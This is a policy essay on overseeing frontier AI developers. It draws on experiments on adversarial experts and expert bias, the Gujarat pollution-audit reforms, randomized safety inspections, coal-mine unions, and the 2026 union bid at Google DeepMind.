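A whistleblower's tip or an incident report could serve as the clue for critics of AI companies. Critics without one are in the position of the uninformed Mr. Right, and an official who can question the company should do better. This is an argument for a regulator with investigative powers, but it doesn't extend to assessment by agreement, in which the evaluator does not control the inquiry.

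In Shin's model, when the decisive fact never comes out, the arbitrator draws conclusions from what the better-informed party failed to prove. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, found that people did not reason this way. Deciders in the adversarial procedure leaned more towards splitting the money equally, and in the version of the paper published in 2004, inquisitorial decisions were also more accurate in these cases. A regulator who compromises between the two sides rewards a company for hiding evidence. The burden of proof supported by Shin's model would therefore work better as a written rule, because the regulator would not have to decide what to infer from missing evidence.

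### When experts contradict each other

Regulators, board members and jurors often lack the knowledge to settle a technical dispute themselves. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, put 324 students in a similar position. They had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a problem from a standard American maths test, and they gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

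Before choosing, the participants heard from two "experts", fellow students who had seen the solution. One expert earned 50 cents for every participant who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The participants knew that the experts had opposed interests, but not which expert wanted them to succeed. The table compares their chance of a correct answer with that of a control group who worked alone.

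| Rules for the two experts | Increase in the chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Competition only | 14 percentage points |
| $15 fine for lying | 56 points |
| $1 fine for lying | 51 points |
| 50% chance that the experimenter corrects a lie | 23 points |
| The same, plus a $1 fine if caught | 46 points |
| Experts exchange reasons, at no cost | 44 points |

Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that competition alone improves decisions, but their evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gain just includes zero, and participants in that group did not earn reliably more money than the control group. The benefit was concentrated in rounds where both experts, including the one with a reason to mislead, gave the right answer. Accuracy rose by 37 points in those rounds. Participants seem to have assumed that two opponents who agree must be right, and this assumption was nearly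 always correct because both experts lied only twice. A regulator could use the same rule of thumb when a company and a hostile critic report the same fault.

Fines made a larger difference, even when the fine was only $1 and a successful liar could earn as much as $5.50. But the experimenters always knew who had lied. An AI regulator could fine a company for misreporting a test score, but would struggle to prove that a forecast of a model's risks was dishonest.

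The exchange of reasons most resembles a public argument between a company and its critics. Each expert could give up to three reasons and answer the other's. The expert who gained from wrong answers lied every time, so participants always heard contradictory advice. They still did much better than the control group. A good hint about a maths problem lets the listener check the answer. Arguments about AI will help a lay judge in the same way when she can check them, as in a dispute over whether a company ran a particular test. They will help less when she has to judge whether the test would have caught a rare failure.

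### Experts and the side that hires them

These experiments openly assigned people to act as advocates, whereas an outside evaluator is supposed to be impartial, whoever pays. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether professionals can stay impartial. The participants were 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists who believed they were consulting on a real legal case. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they took free training in two standard tools for assessing offenders, then returned about three weeks later to score files for $100 each. A lawyer briefed them for about 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same sex offenders' files.

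On a checklist of psychopathic traits scored out of 40, the prosecution's experts gave the three main offenders about three points more than the defence's experts did. Across the two tools, the differences were as large as 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect by psychology's usual standards. The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of these pairs, while ordinary measurement error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%.

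The experts' experience and specialty did not explain the differences. Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most people in the field try to be objective and that some of the experts showed no bias. When the researchers later sent participants their scores, most thought the problem lay with other kinds of expert. Public employees blamed private practitioners, and older experts blamed younger ones.

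Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to judge whether an accusation of child abuse was credible. The average rating out of 100 was about 20 among those working for the defence, 27 among those working for the victim's lawyer and 28 among those working for the court. These differences just missed statistical significance. The side they worked for did have a small effect on their choice of evidence, as those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the accusation than those working for the victim's lawyer. A structured method for comparing rival explanations did not reduce this effect. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier teams who used the same letters from the hiring side to try to produce allegiance, a bias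 towards that side. Only one team succeeded.

Differences between cases may explain part of this variation. Otzipka and Volbert cite research in which allegiance appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous, and Murrie's experts showed less allegiance on the more standardised of their two tools. Evidence about the risks of a new AI model is often ambiguous, and there is seldom a standard method for scoring it, so evaluators may be more prone to allegiance than forensic psychologists.

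It is also unclear whether loyalty to the paying side causes the effect. In both experiments the hiring side also argued its view of the case, so the experts may have been persuaded by the only argument they heard. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of research on legal procedure, suggests that playing a partisan role changes what people believe as well as what they say. An evaluator who works inside an AI company could come to share its outlook in the same way, even if a charity pays her.

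Outside the laboratory, experts can also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Two-thirds would take a capital case from anyone, whether the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Researchers who think AI companies are reckless may likewise refuse to work for them, which leaves the companies with more sympathetic evaluators even before they pay anyone.

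By the same reasoning, an evaluator funded by a company's opponents may overstate a risk as sincerely as the company's evaluator understates it, and neither is likely to notice. A regulator who receives only the company's report has no warning of this bias. With both reports, she can at least see how far apart they are, although the truth need not lie halfway between them. Agreeing on scoring rules before the tests and not telling graders which side hired them would both leave less room for bias. Brundage's proposal that companies pay auditors but not select them would address the cause of the bias more directly, and researchers have tested similar changes in the field.

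### How far the results carry over

Most participants in these experiments were students working on short tasks. Professional experience may not have changed the results much, since the practising professionals in Murrie's study showed a strong effect. More time could change them, because a safety review may last weeks, and a determined critic could use those weeks to find something she would miss in an hour.

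The experimenters also wrote the facts or knew the right answers in advance. The students in Lind and colleagues' experiment got a fact each time they paid for one, so they only had to decide how many to buy. But evaluators of AI models often have to invent the test that reveals a fault. If partisans are more inventive as well as more persistent, the experiment underestimates the value of opposition.

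Finally, the parties in these experiments would not deal with each other again. Boudreau and McCubbins replaced the experts after each problem so that nobody could build a reputation. In AI policy, by contrast, a watchdog that exaggerates may lose its audience. Scholz's case for cooperation also depends on memory of past conduct. These experiments can therefore compare opposed parties with a neutral investigator, but they cannot test either against the long relationship he describes.

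## Field experiments on auditors and inspectors

The forensic experts in Murrie's experiment gave scores that tended to favour the side that hired them, but no real case depended on those scores. Economists have run trials with working auditors and inspectors, whose findings could get a factory's electricity cut off. These trials test whether a neutral checker's honesty depends on who chooses and pays him, and whether more checking reduces harm, but they don't set a critic against a company.

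### Auditors who worked for the factories

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required highly polluting plants to have a yearly outside audit. An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had safeguards on paper. A plant that filed no audit risked closure. Auditors needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

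*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the market that resulted. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants reported paying $480 on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. At those prices, an auditor who took every measurement lost money. He made more by writing down plausible numbers instead, and a reputation for leniency brought him more clients.

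The regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them only a formal review. Manufacturers then asked the court to scrap the scheme because the regulator did nothing with them. As Pande (2016) recounts in a teaching case, the court refused in 2010 and ordered the regulator to act on the reports. Gujarat already had compulsory audits, qualified auditors and penalties for lying, but its audits were still unreliable.

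### Changing who chooses and who pays

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. A lottery put 233 plants into the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use him.
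2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool that the researchers had raised. This covered the cost of the measurements and left a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same place in the plant and with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat visit but got no warning of one.
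4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading and divided it by the usual spread of readings, so that they could average across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants in the old system. The auditors there didn't expect this, and the regulator never received the results, so the readings show how auditors behaved when they thought nobody would check.

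In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract the least attention. About 73% of them were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The table gives approximate figures for all the pollutants combined.

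| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat reading | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%, but some cheating continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

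In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants where the lottery had placed them than at the plants that had hired them, so the new system did not work by attracting more honest people. Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that they were making numbers up, whereas Murrie's experts seem to have believed their own scores.

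### Less pollution, mostly from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both systems. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction.

This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.4 standard deviations, and a few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11. They argue against the cap because those plants had records of breaking the rules, and other samples taken there were also far above average.

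Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for the worst polluters, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest audit. When its inspectors found a plant polluting at up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants above ten times the limit.

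The researchers estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Which part did the work

The lottery determined only whether a plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats a few of their readings. An auditor the plant can't dismiss will still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost.

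There is weaker evidence about the effects of some parts of the new system. The pollution that auditors reported under it drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. Reports in the old system showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although something else may have changed at the same time. The risk of having a reading checked seems to have mattered too. In the late round of repeat readings, which covered plants in both systems, auditors who had recently been checked reported more accurately at old-system plants, presumably because they realised that checks could now happen there. Their reports from new-system plants, where checks had been routine for nearly two years, did not change.

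The higher fee probably let auditors afford to take real measurements, but it did not make doing so profitable. The researchers estimated that measuring instead of inventing numbers cost an auditor about $520 more per plant, while the average fee rose by $420.

The experiment also changed both who chose the auditor and who paid him. Under Brundage's rule for AI audits, companies would still pay the auditor but not choose it. Gujarat later adopted a similar rule. Since 2015, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed price for the audit. Academic auditors recheck the work, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a summary by the organisation that helped fund the experiment. National rules issued in 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change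 notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

Officials evidently found the reform workable, but that doesn't show whether auditors stayed honest. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might fade after the two-year study, for instance if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

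Credit ratings offer some evidence on the effect of who pays, considered alone. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The payment arrangements were not randomly assigned, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

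### Why more inspections changed little

The Gujarat regulator also sends out its own inspectors, and the same economists tested whether it should send them more often. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment that used a lottery to assign extra inspections to 481 of 960 highly polluting plants and inspected the other 479 as before. Each plant in the first group was certain to get a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. Inspectors couldn't choose where the extra visits went. The number of inspections more than doubled.

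*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the extra random inspections hardly improved pollution control and raised compliance only slightly, which it attributes to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected most. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator chose, and it reserved its harshest penalties for those violators.

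The researchers fitted a model of the regulator's choices to the experiment's data to separate the effect of the number of inspections from the effect of how the regulator targeted them. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model, since no group of plants received extra inspections chosen by the regulator. They also found that the regulator knew too little about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

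Random assignment helped in the audit experiment because it stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors, whereas in the inspection experiment it stopped inspectors from using what they knew. The second result supports Scholz's advice to save thorough inspections for evasive firms, and Ayres and Braithwaite's wish to leave regulators their discretion. But Gujarat's regulator used its discretion to go after the worst polluters. A captured regulator might use it to avoid them, and then random visits could do better.

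### Random inspections in California

Random inspections seem to have done more good in American workplaces. Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 that were eligible but not inspected. They matched each inspected firm with one from the same industry and part of the state, choosing the closest in number of employees when several qualified.

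Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The estimates are imprecise, and the data are compatible with falls as small as 2% in injuries and 8% in cost. Levine (2012) added, in testimony to Congress under the same title, that the decline in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

The team took its injury figures from workers' compensation claims rather than the logs that firms keep for the safety agency, because inspectors often make a firm keep better records. Its logged injuries may then rise even as the workplace gets safer. Levine gives an example from the late 1980s, when the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

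Some of OSHA's opponents call it a job-killer, so the team also looked for harm to the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Employment, payroll, sales and credit ratings didn't reliably change either. But the team could have missed a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for sales runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

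Although Cal/OSHA chose firms by lottery, the study isn't a true randomised trial. The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency drew its names, so they couldn't tell which firms the lottery had passed over, and they had to build their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they visited. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the article's causal evidence as "moderate" in a review, but noted that injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections.

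The same researchers later studied a federal programme in which they did know the full list, which covered 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports 4% fewer serious injuries at inspected workplaces over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports 9% fewer over five years.

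The 4% figure is the safer of the two because the researchers committed to the analysis behind it in advance. It may be too low, though, because about a quarter of the workplaces the lottery passed over got an inspection within the next three years anyway. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would do the most good, which fits the result from Gujarat.

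These studies don't show that inspections worked through fear. Levine mentions that firms may comply because an inspector cites a violation, tells them something they didn't know, or makes them think about safety. A friendly adviser could do the last two. Learning something new may also explain why random visits helped in California but not in Gujarat, since an ordinary firm can have hazards it doesn't know about, while a factory that hasn't paid for a filter usually knows it lacks one.

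### Applying the results to frontier developers

The Gujarat system relied on repeat measurements. Two people who sample the same pipe in the same fortnight should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit. But there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk from AI, and no legal limit on it. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, they may have tested different things, and a regulator would not know which deserved the bonus for accuracy.

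Many of a developer's safety claims are narrower than that. A developer may report how often a model refused a fixed set of dangerous requests, or that it ran a certain test on the version it released. A second team with access to the same version could repeat a random sample of such tests, and a regulator could pay the original evaluators according to how closely their results matched the second team's.

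These findings help show whether AI needs critics who oppose the companies or only critics who are independent of them. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for advocates assumes that nobody can pay for good evidence directly. The researchers in Gujarat could pay for it, and neutral auditors became much more honest even though nobody gained from a finding of guilt. Where a second team can repeat an AI test, well-paid neutral evaluators may be enough. The case for advocates is stronger for judgements that nobody can recheck, such as how likely a model is to cause a disaster, but neither the Gujarat study nor the California study tested advocates.

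Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so an auditor who upset one plant could expect work at others. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers and few qualified evaluators, so a lottery might choose among three or four teams who all know the company well. Each new team would also need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn. They add that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, but that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without a regulator watching.

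A similar trial of AI developers is almost impossible because there are so few of them. The California team needed 818 firms, in industries where injuries are common, to detect a 9% fall in injury rates. Nobody can compare rates of AI catastrophe this way. A regulator could still randomise within companies, for example by drawing lots to decide which evaluator runs which test, and learn whether the reports become more accurate, though accuracy would be an intermediate outcome.

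Auditor independence might also achieve less in AI than it did in Gujarat. The old audits there were so bad that almost any honest measurement was an improvement. Bak-Coleman worries that AI evaluators soften their conclusions, and repeating a test won't reveal this if the original result was correct. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because the regulator was willing to cut off their electricity. An accurate report on an AI model will change less if no authority is prepared to act on it.

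A final difficulty is that companies can prepare for visits they expect. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day, so the repeat visits had to be unannounced. A developer that knows when an evaluator will test a model, and on what, can prepare in the same way. Under assessment by agreement, an evaluator can make surprise visits only if the company has agreed to them.

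## Unions and safety, from coal mines to AI companies

Employees see what a company does between an auditor's visits, but someone who reports a danger may lose her job. A union can protect her and negotiate over what the company does about the danger. Unlike an auditor, a union openly represents one side, and its members' dues pay for its work. Much of the evidence on unions and safety concerns actual harm, because researchers have compared deaths and injuries in workplaces with and without unions.

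### How a union could make a workplace safer

The United Mine Workers of America (UMWA), the main union of American coal miners, has safety committees at individual mines, whose work Morantz (2013) describes in *Coal Mine Safety*. Committee members do their own inspections, accompany government inspectors and attend the meetings before and after each visit. They also take up individual miners' complaints, train their colleagues and keep track of appeals. In extreme cases a committee can shut down a dangerous section of the mine.

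Some of these powers come from the law and some from the union's contract. American law gives workers in most private industries the right to ask OSHA, the federal safety agency, for an inspection and to take part in it. A worker on her own may not know she has these rights, or may be afraid to use them. *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang, 2022) describes how unions explain such rights, help people use them and press for strict enforcement. The power to close part of a mine goes further, and the UMWA has it only because the union won it in bargaining with the coal operators. But bargaining involves trade-offs, and a union may prefer higher wages to safer equipment.

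### Deaths and injuries in American coal mines

Morantz compared union and non-union mines using records of nearly every underground bituminous coal mine in the United States between 1993 and 2010. Of the 2,635 mines, 355 had a union for at least some of that time.

Union mines were older than nonunion mines, had more than three times as many workers on average, and were much more likely to use longwall mining, in which a machine cuts along a wide face of coal. Morantz adjusted for these differences, and for each mine's productivity, its district, the size of the company that controlled it, and its recent injuries and penalties. For the years from 1998, she also adjusted for geology, using confidential data on the number and thickness of the coal seams.

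Union miners may also report more injuries because they have less to fear from their employer. This matters most for minor injuries and for strains that build up slowly, where it is hard to show that work was the cause. She therefore focused on deaths and what she calls traumatic injuries, such as fractures, amputations and burns. The table gives her main estimates. The right-hand column covers only mines that gained or lost a union during the period, and compares each mine with itself.

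| Outcome | Union mines compared with non-union mines | The same mine with a union compared with without one |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries | 35% more | 38% more |
| All injuries | 15% more | 21% more |
| Traumatic injuries | 24% fewer | 10% fewer (could be chance) |
| Deaths | 65% fewer | 62% fewer |

In the middle column, the 95% confidence interval is 14% to 32% for the fall in traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% for the fall in deaths. The second range is so wide because there were only 353 deaths in 18 years, 75 of them at union mines. When Morantz also adjusted for geology, the fall in traumatic injuries grew to 31%, while the fall in deaths was 58% and only marginally significant. A researcher who had looked only at total injuries might have concluded that unions made mines more dangerous.

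The benefit was clearest in big mines. Among the largest quarter of mines, those with a union had 30% fewer traumatic injuries and 69% fewer deaths than those without. Among the smallest quarter, traumatic injuries did not reliably differ between union and non-union mines. Morantz suggests that unions in small mines may struggle to set up an active committee, carry out their own inspections and accompany government inspectors every time.

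### Were the union mines safer to begin with?

Miners choose whether to unionise, so the two groups may have differed in ways Morantz couldn't measure. Most researchers who have considered this think dangerous workplaces are more likely to unionise, because workers there have more to gain. In that case her estimates are too low. But companies that neglect safety may also fight unions hardest, which would leave the worst mines without one and make her estimates too high. Morantz thinks this is plausible but knows of no research that confirms it.

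The decline of mining unions could also have distorted the comparison. The share of mines with a union fell from 18% in 1993 to 9% in 2010. If badly run union mines were the first to close or to lose their unions, the remaining union mines would look safer even if unions had done nothing to improve safety.

Union miners were also older. Their median age was 51 in 2010, compared with about 45 for non-union miners, according to a small national survey. Morantz doubts that age explains much of the gap in traumatic injuries, because that gap widened a lot during the 1990s while the gap in the share of young miners hardly changed. She had no usable data on experience or total pay.

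Comparing each mine with itself removes any difference that stays constant over time, such as a weak roof. In this comparison the fall in deaths remains, but the fall in traumatic injuries shrinks to 10%, and it disappears once Morantz adjusts for geology. She puts little weight on these results because only 164 mines changed union status, and more than half of them went through another major change at around the same time, such as a new owner or a halving of production. Her caution is reasonable, but it means that her estimate for traumatic injuries depends on comparisons between different mines. Unions probably did make large mines safer, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

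### Why earlier studies found no benefit

Studies of American coal mines in the 1970s found either no effect or more injuries at union mines. One of them, by Appleton and Baker, covered 213 mines in 1978 and suggested that the union's system for allocating jobs might be to blame. These studies had poorer data, and before 1978 many mines were bad at reporting accidents. But when Morantz applied a method like Appleton and Baker's to her later data, she got results similar to her main ones. Their method therefore doesn't seem to explain why they found no benefit, and unions may really have done less for safety in the 1970s.

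Her data also suggest that the benefit is recent. Between 1993 and 1998, union mines had only 8% fewer traumatic injuries, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 33% in the next six years and 31% in the six after that.

She considers several explanations. Government inspectors spend more time at union mines and propose higher fines there for serious violations, but they give the most extra attention to small mines, and the safety benefit is greatest at large ones. The union might have given up wage increases in exchange for safety, but she found little sign of this. She thinks the most promising explanation is that the union took years to train people to use their rights. Strikes dominated the 1970s, with 414 at bituminous mines in 1978 alone. After Rich Trumka became the union's president in 1982, it paid for committee members to train, and by the late 1980s it was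 training ordinary members too. "It can take a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture," a union official told her. This explanation suits the union, and Morantz admits that the evidence for it is thin.

If it is right, a new staff committee at an AI company might also achieve little at first. The Coal Act brought in comprehensive federal enforcement in 1969, but unions' safety benefit becomes clear in Morantz's data only about thirty years later. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months.

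### Close elections

American employees usually vote on whether to have a union. A workplace where the union won 51% of the vote should be much like one where it won 49%, so comparing the two avoids much of the selection problem. Sojourner and Yang did this with 31,052 workplaces that voted between 1985 and 2009. Where the union won, OSHA inspected more often, union representatives were present at a larger share of the inspections, and inspectors cited more violations and imposed higher penalties.

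The method failed one of its checks. If nobody can manipulate a close vote, the number of elections at each level of support should change smoothly around 50%. It changed abruptly, so companies or unions may have tipped some close results. The method passed another check, since before the vote, workplaces where the union narrowly won had looked no different from those where it narrowly lost.

More enforcement doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. *Effects of Unionization on Workplace Safety* (Sojourner 2014), an earlier report on the same project, looked at deaths and concluded that either unions had little effect or the measure was too noisy to detect an effect. OSHA's enforcement records contained only about two-fifths as many deaths as a more complete federal count.

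*Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) used better accident data and found no detectable change in the average accident rate after a narrow union win. Unions seemed to reduce accidents at workplaces that were already fairly safe, with fewer than 2 cases a year per 100 full-time workers, but the results for more dangerous workplaces were inconclusive. An earlier version, *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety* (2017), covered only manufacturing and concluded that union elections improved safety. The later version also found the clearest improvement in manufacturing, so the two conflict less than they seem to. It found a clearer improvement in larger groups of workers too, which fits Morantz's results for large mines.

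Extra inspections might barely change the average number of injuries. OSHA inspected about 3 in every 100 of the workplaces Sojourner and Yang studied each year after the vote. If a union doubled that rate, up to 15 more workplaces in every 100 would have had an inspection after five years. If each inspection cut injuries by 9.4% for five years, as the study of random inspections in California estimated, the average across all 100 would fall by about 1.4%, too little for most studies to detect. The government inspects coal mines much more intensively, so a union committee there has many more visits to join.

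Studies of close elections may also understate what an established union can do. Only about half of the workplaces that vote for a union sign a first contract, and the rest never get negotiated powers like the UMWA's right to close a section. The results also apply mostly to unions that barely won, which have to work with a divided workforce.

Other comparisons give conflicting results. The economist Alejandro Donado followed individual workers over time to ask why union members report more injuries than other workers. Allowing for fixed differences between people removed about 40% of the gap, but he found no sign that unions prevented non-fatal injuries. Across American states, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of workers in unions was associated with 2.8% fewer workplace deaths, according to a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network. The direct effect on new members seems too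 small to explain this, since preventing all their deaths would cut the total by only about 1% if they faced average risks. Either unions also protect other workers, perhaps by winning stricter laws, or states with strong unions are safer for other reasons.

### Conflict or consultation?

Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) used a 1990 survey of British manufacturing plants to study joint safety committees, in which managers and workers' representatives discuss hazards. Plants where unions appointed all the workers' representatives on the committee had on average 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than plants where management alone decided about safety. This study has the same selection problem as the research on coal, since a company that agrees to a union committee may already care more about safety. Morantz notes that most comparable studies of particular industries, in Britain and elsewhere,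 found no significant fall in accidents.

In the British committees, managers consulted representatives chosen by the union. It is therefore hard to tell whether the discussion itself reduced injuries or whether it mattered that the union had chosen the representatives.

The history of coal suggests that open conflict did little for safety. Strikes peaked in the 1970s with no visible benefit, although the union's committees were also less well trained then. Scholz's finding that enforcement prevented fewer injuries in states where workers filed more complaints is consistent with this. But the committees that seem to have worked could inspect a mine without an invitation and, if necessary, stop work. The evidence suggests that consultation backed by protected rights improves safety more than either strikes or friendly advice, but no experiment has tested these elements separately.

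### The union bid at Google DeepMind

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that on 5 May DeepMind staff in London asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. If recognised, they would be the first unions at a frontier AI lab. The CWU said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed the bid. Only CWU members voted, though, so the result doesn't show how many of the roughly 1,000 staff the bid would cover support it.

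The bid is mainly about military use of Google's AI. The staff want "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military", in the CWU's words. They also want Google to restore an old pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, to create an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. None of these demands directly concerns accidents, such as a model escaping its test environment, though an ethics body could take up that kind of risk.

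Google turned down voluntary union recognition in a letter on 19 May but agreed to continue discussions through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The union expected a formal ballot within months. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had declined to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports.

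If a union wins recognition through the compulsory procedure, a British employer must negotiate over those three subjects, but anything else needs the employer's agreement. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, an article sympathetic to the union, reported on 1 December that about 1,200 London staff would soon vote. The organisers hoped that more than half would take part. Management was already arguing that the union could negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies people work on. The staff could therefore win the vote and still have no say on the issue that made them organise.

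Recognition would bring one right similar to the miners', because a recognised union in Britain can appoint safety representatives, who may inspect the workplace and see some of the employer's safety documents. Their job is to protect employees, though, so they could challenge a blocked fire exit at the office but would have no special right to examine a model that might help someone build a weapon.

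Staff have already won a change in what they can say after leaving. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had supported the union, resigned in October and publicly criticised Google's military work and her contract, which barred her for life from disparaging the company. Other staff objected that such a clause could silence warnings about AI risks, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In early November Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, and Steinhorn reports that it is also looking to amend existing contracts. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a Google executive also told UK staff the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise it. This is less secure than deleting the clause, because a later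 executive could reverse the decision.

The law has also helped the unions. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new British rule gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and that Google will let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices.

### What staff pressure has won elsewhere

The best-known success came in 2018, when Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and published its pledge on weapons and surveillance. But the pledge was not binding, and Google removed it from its website in February 2025. By the time of the 2026 Pentagon deal, employees could no longer point to the pledge, and they had no right to take part in the decision.

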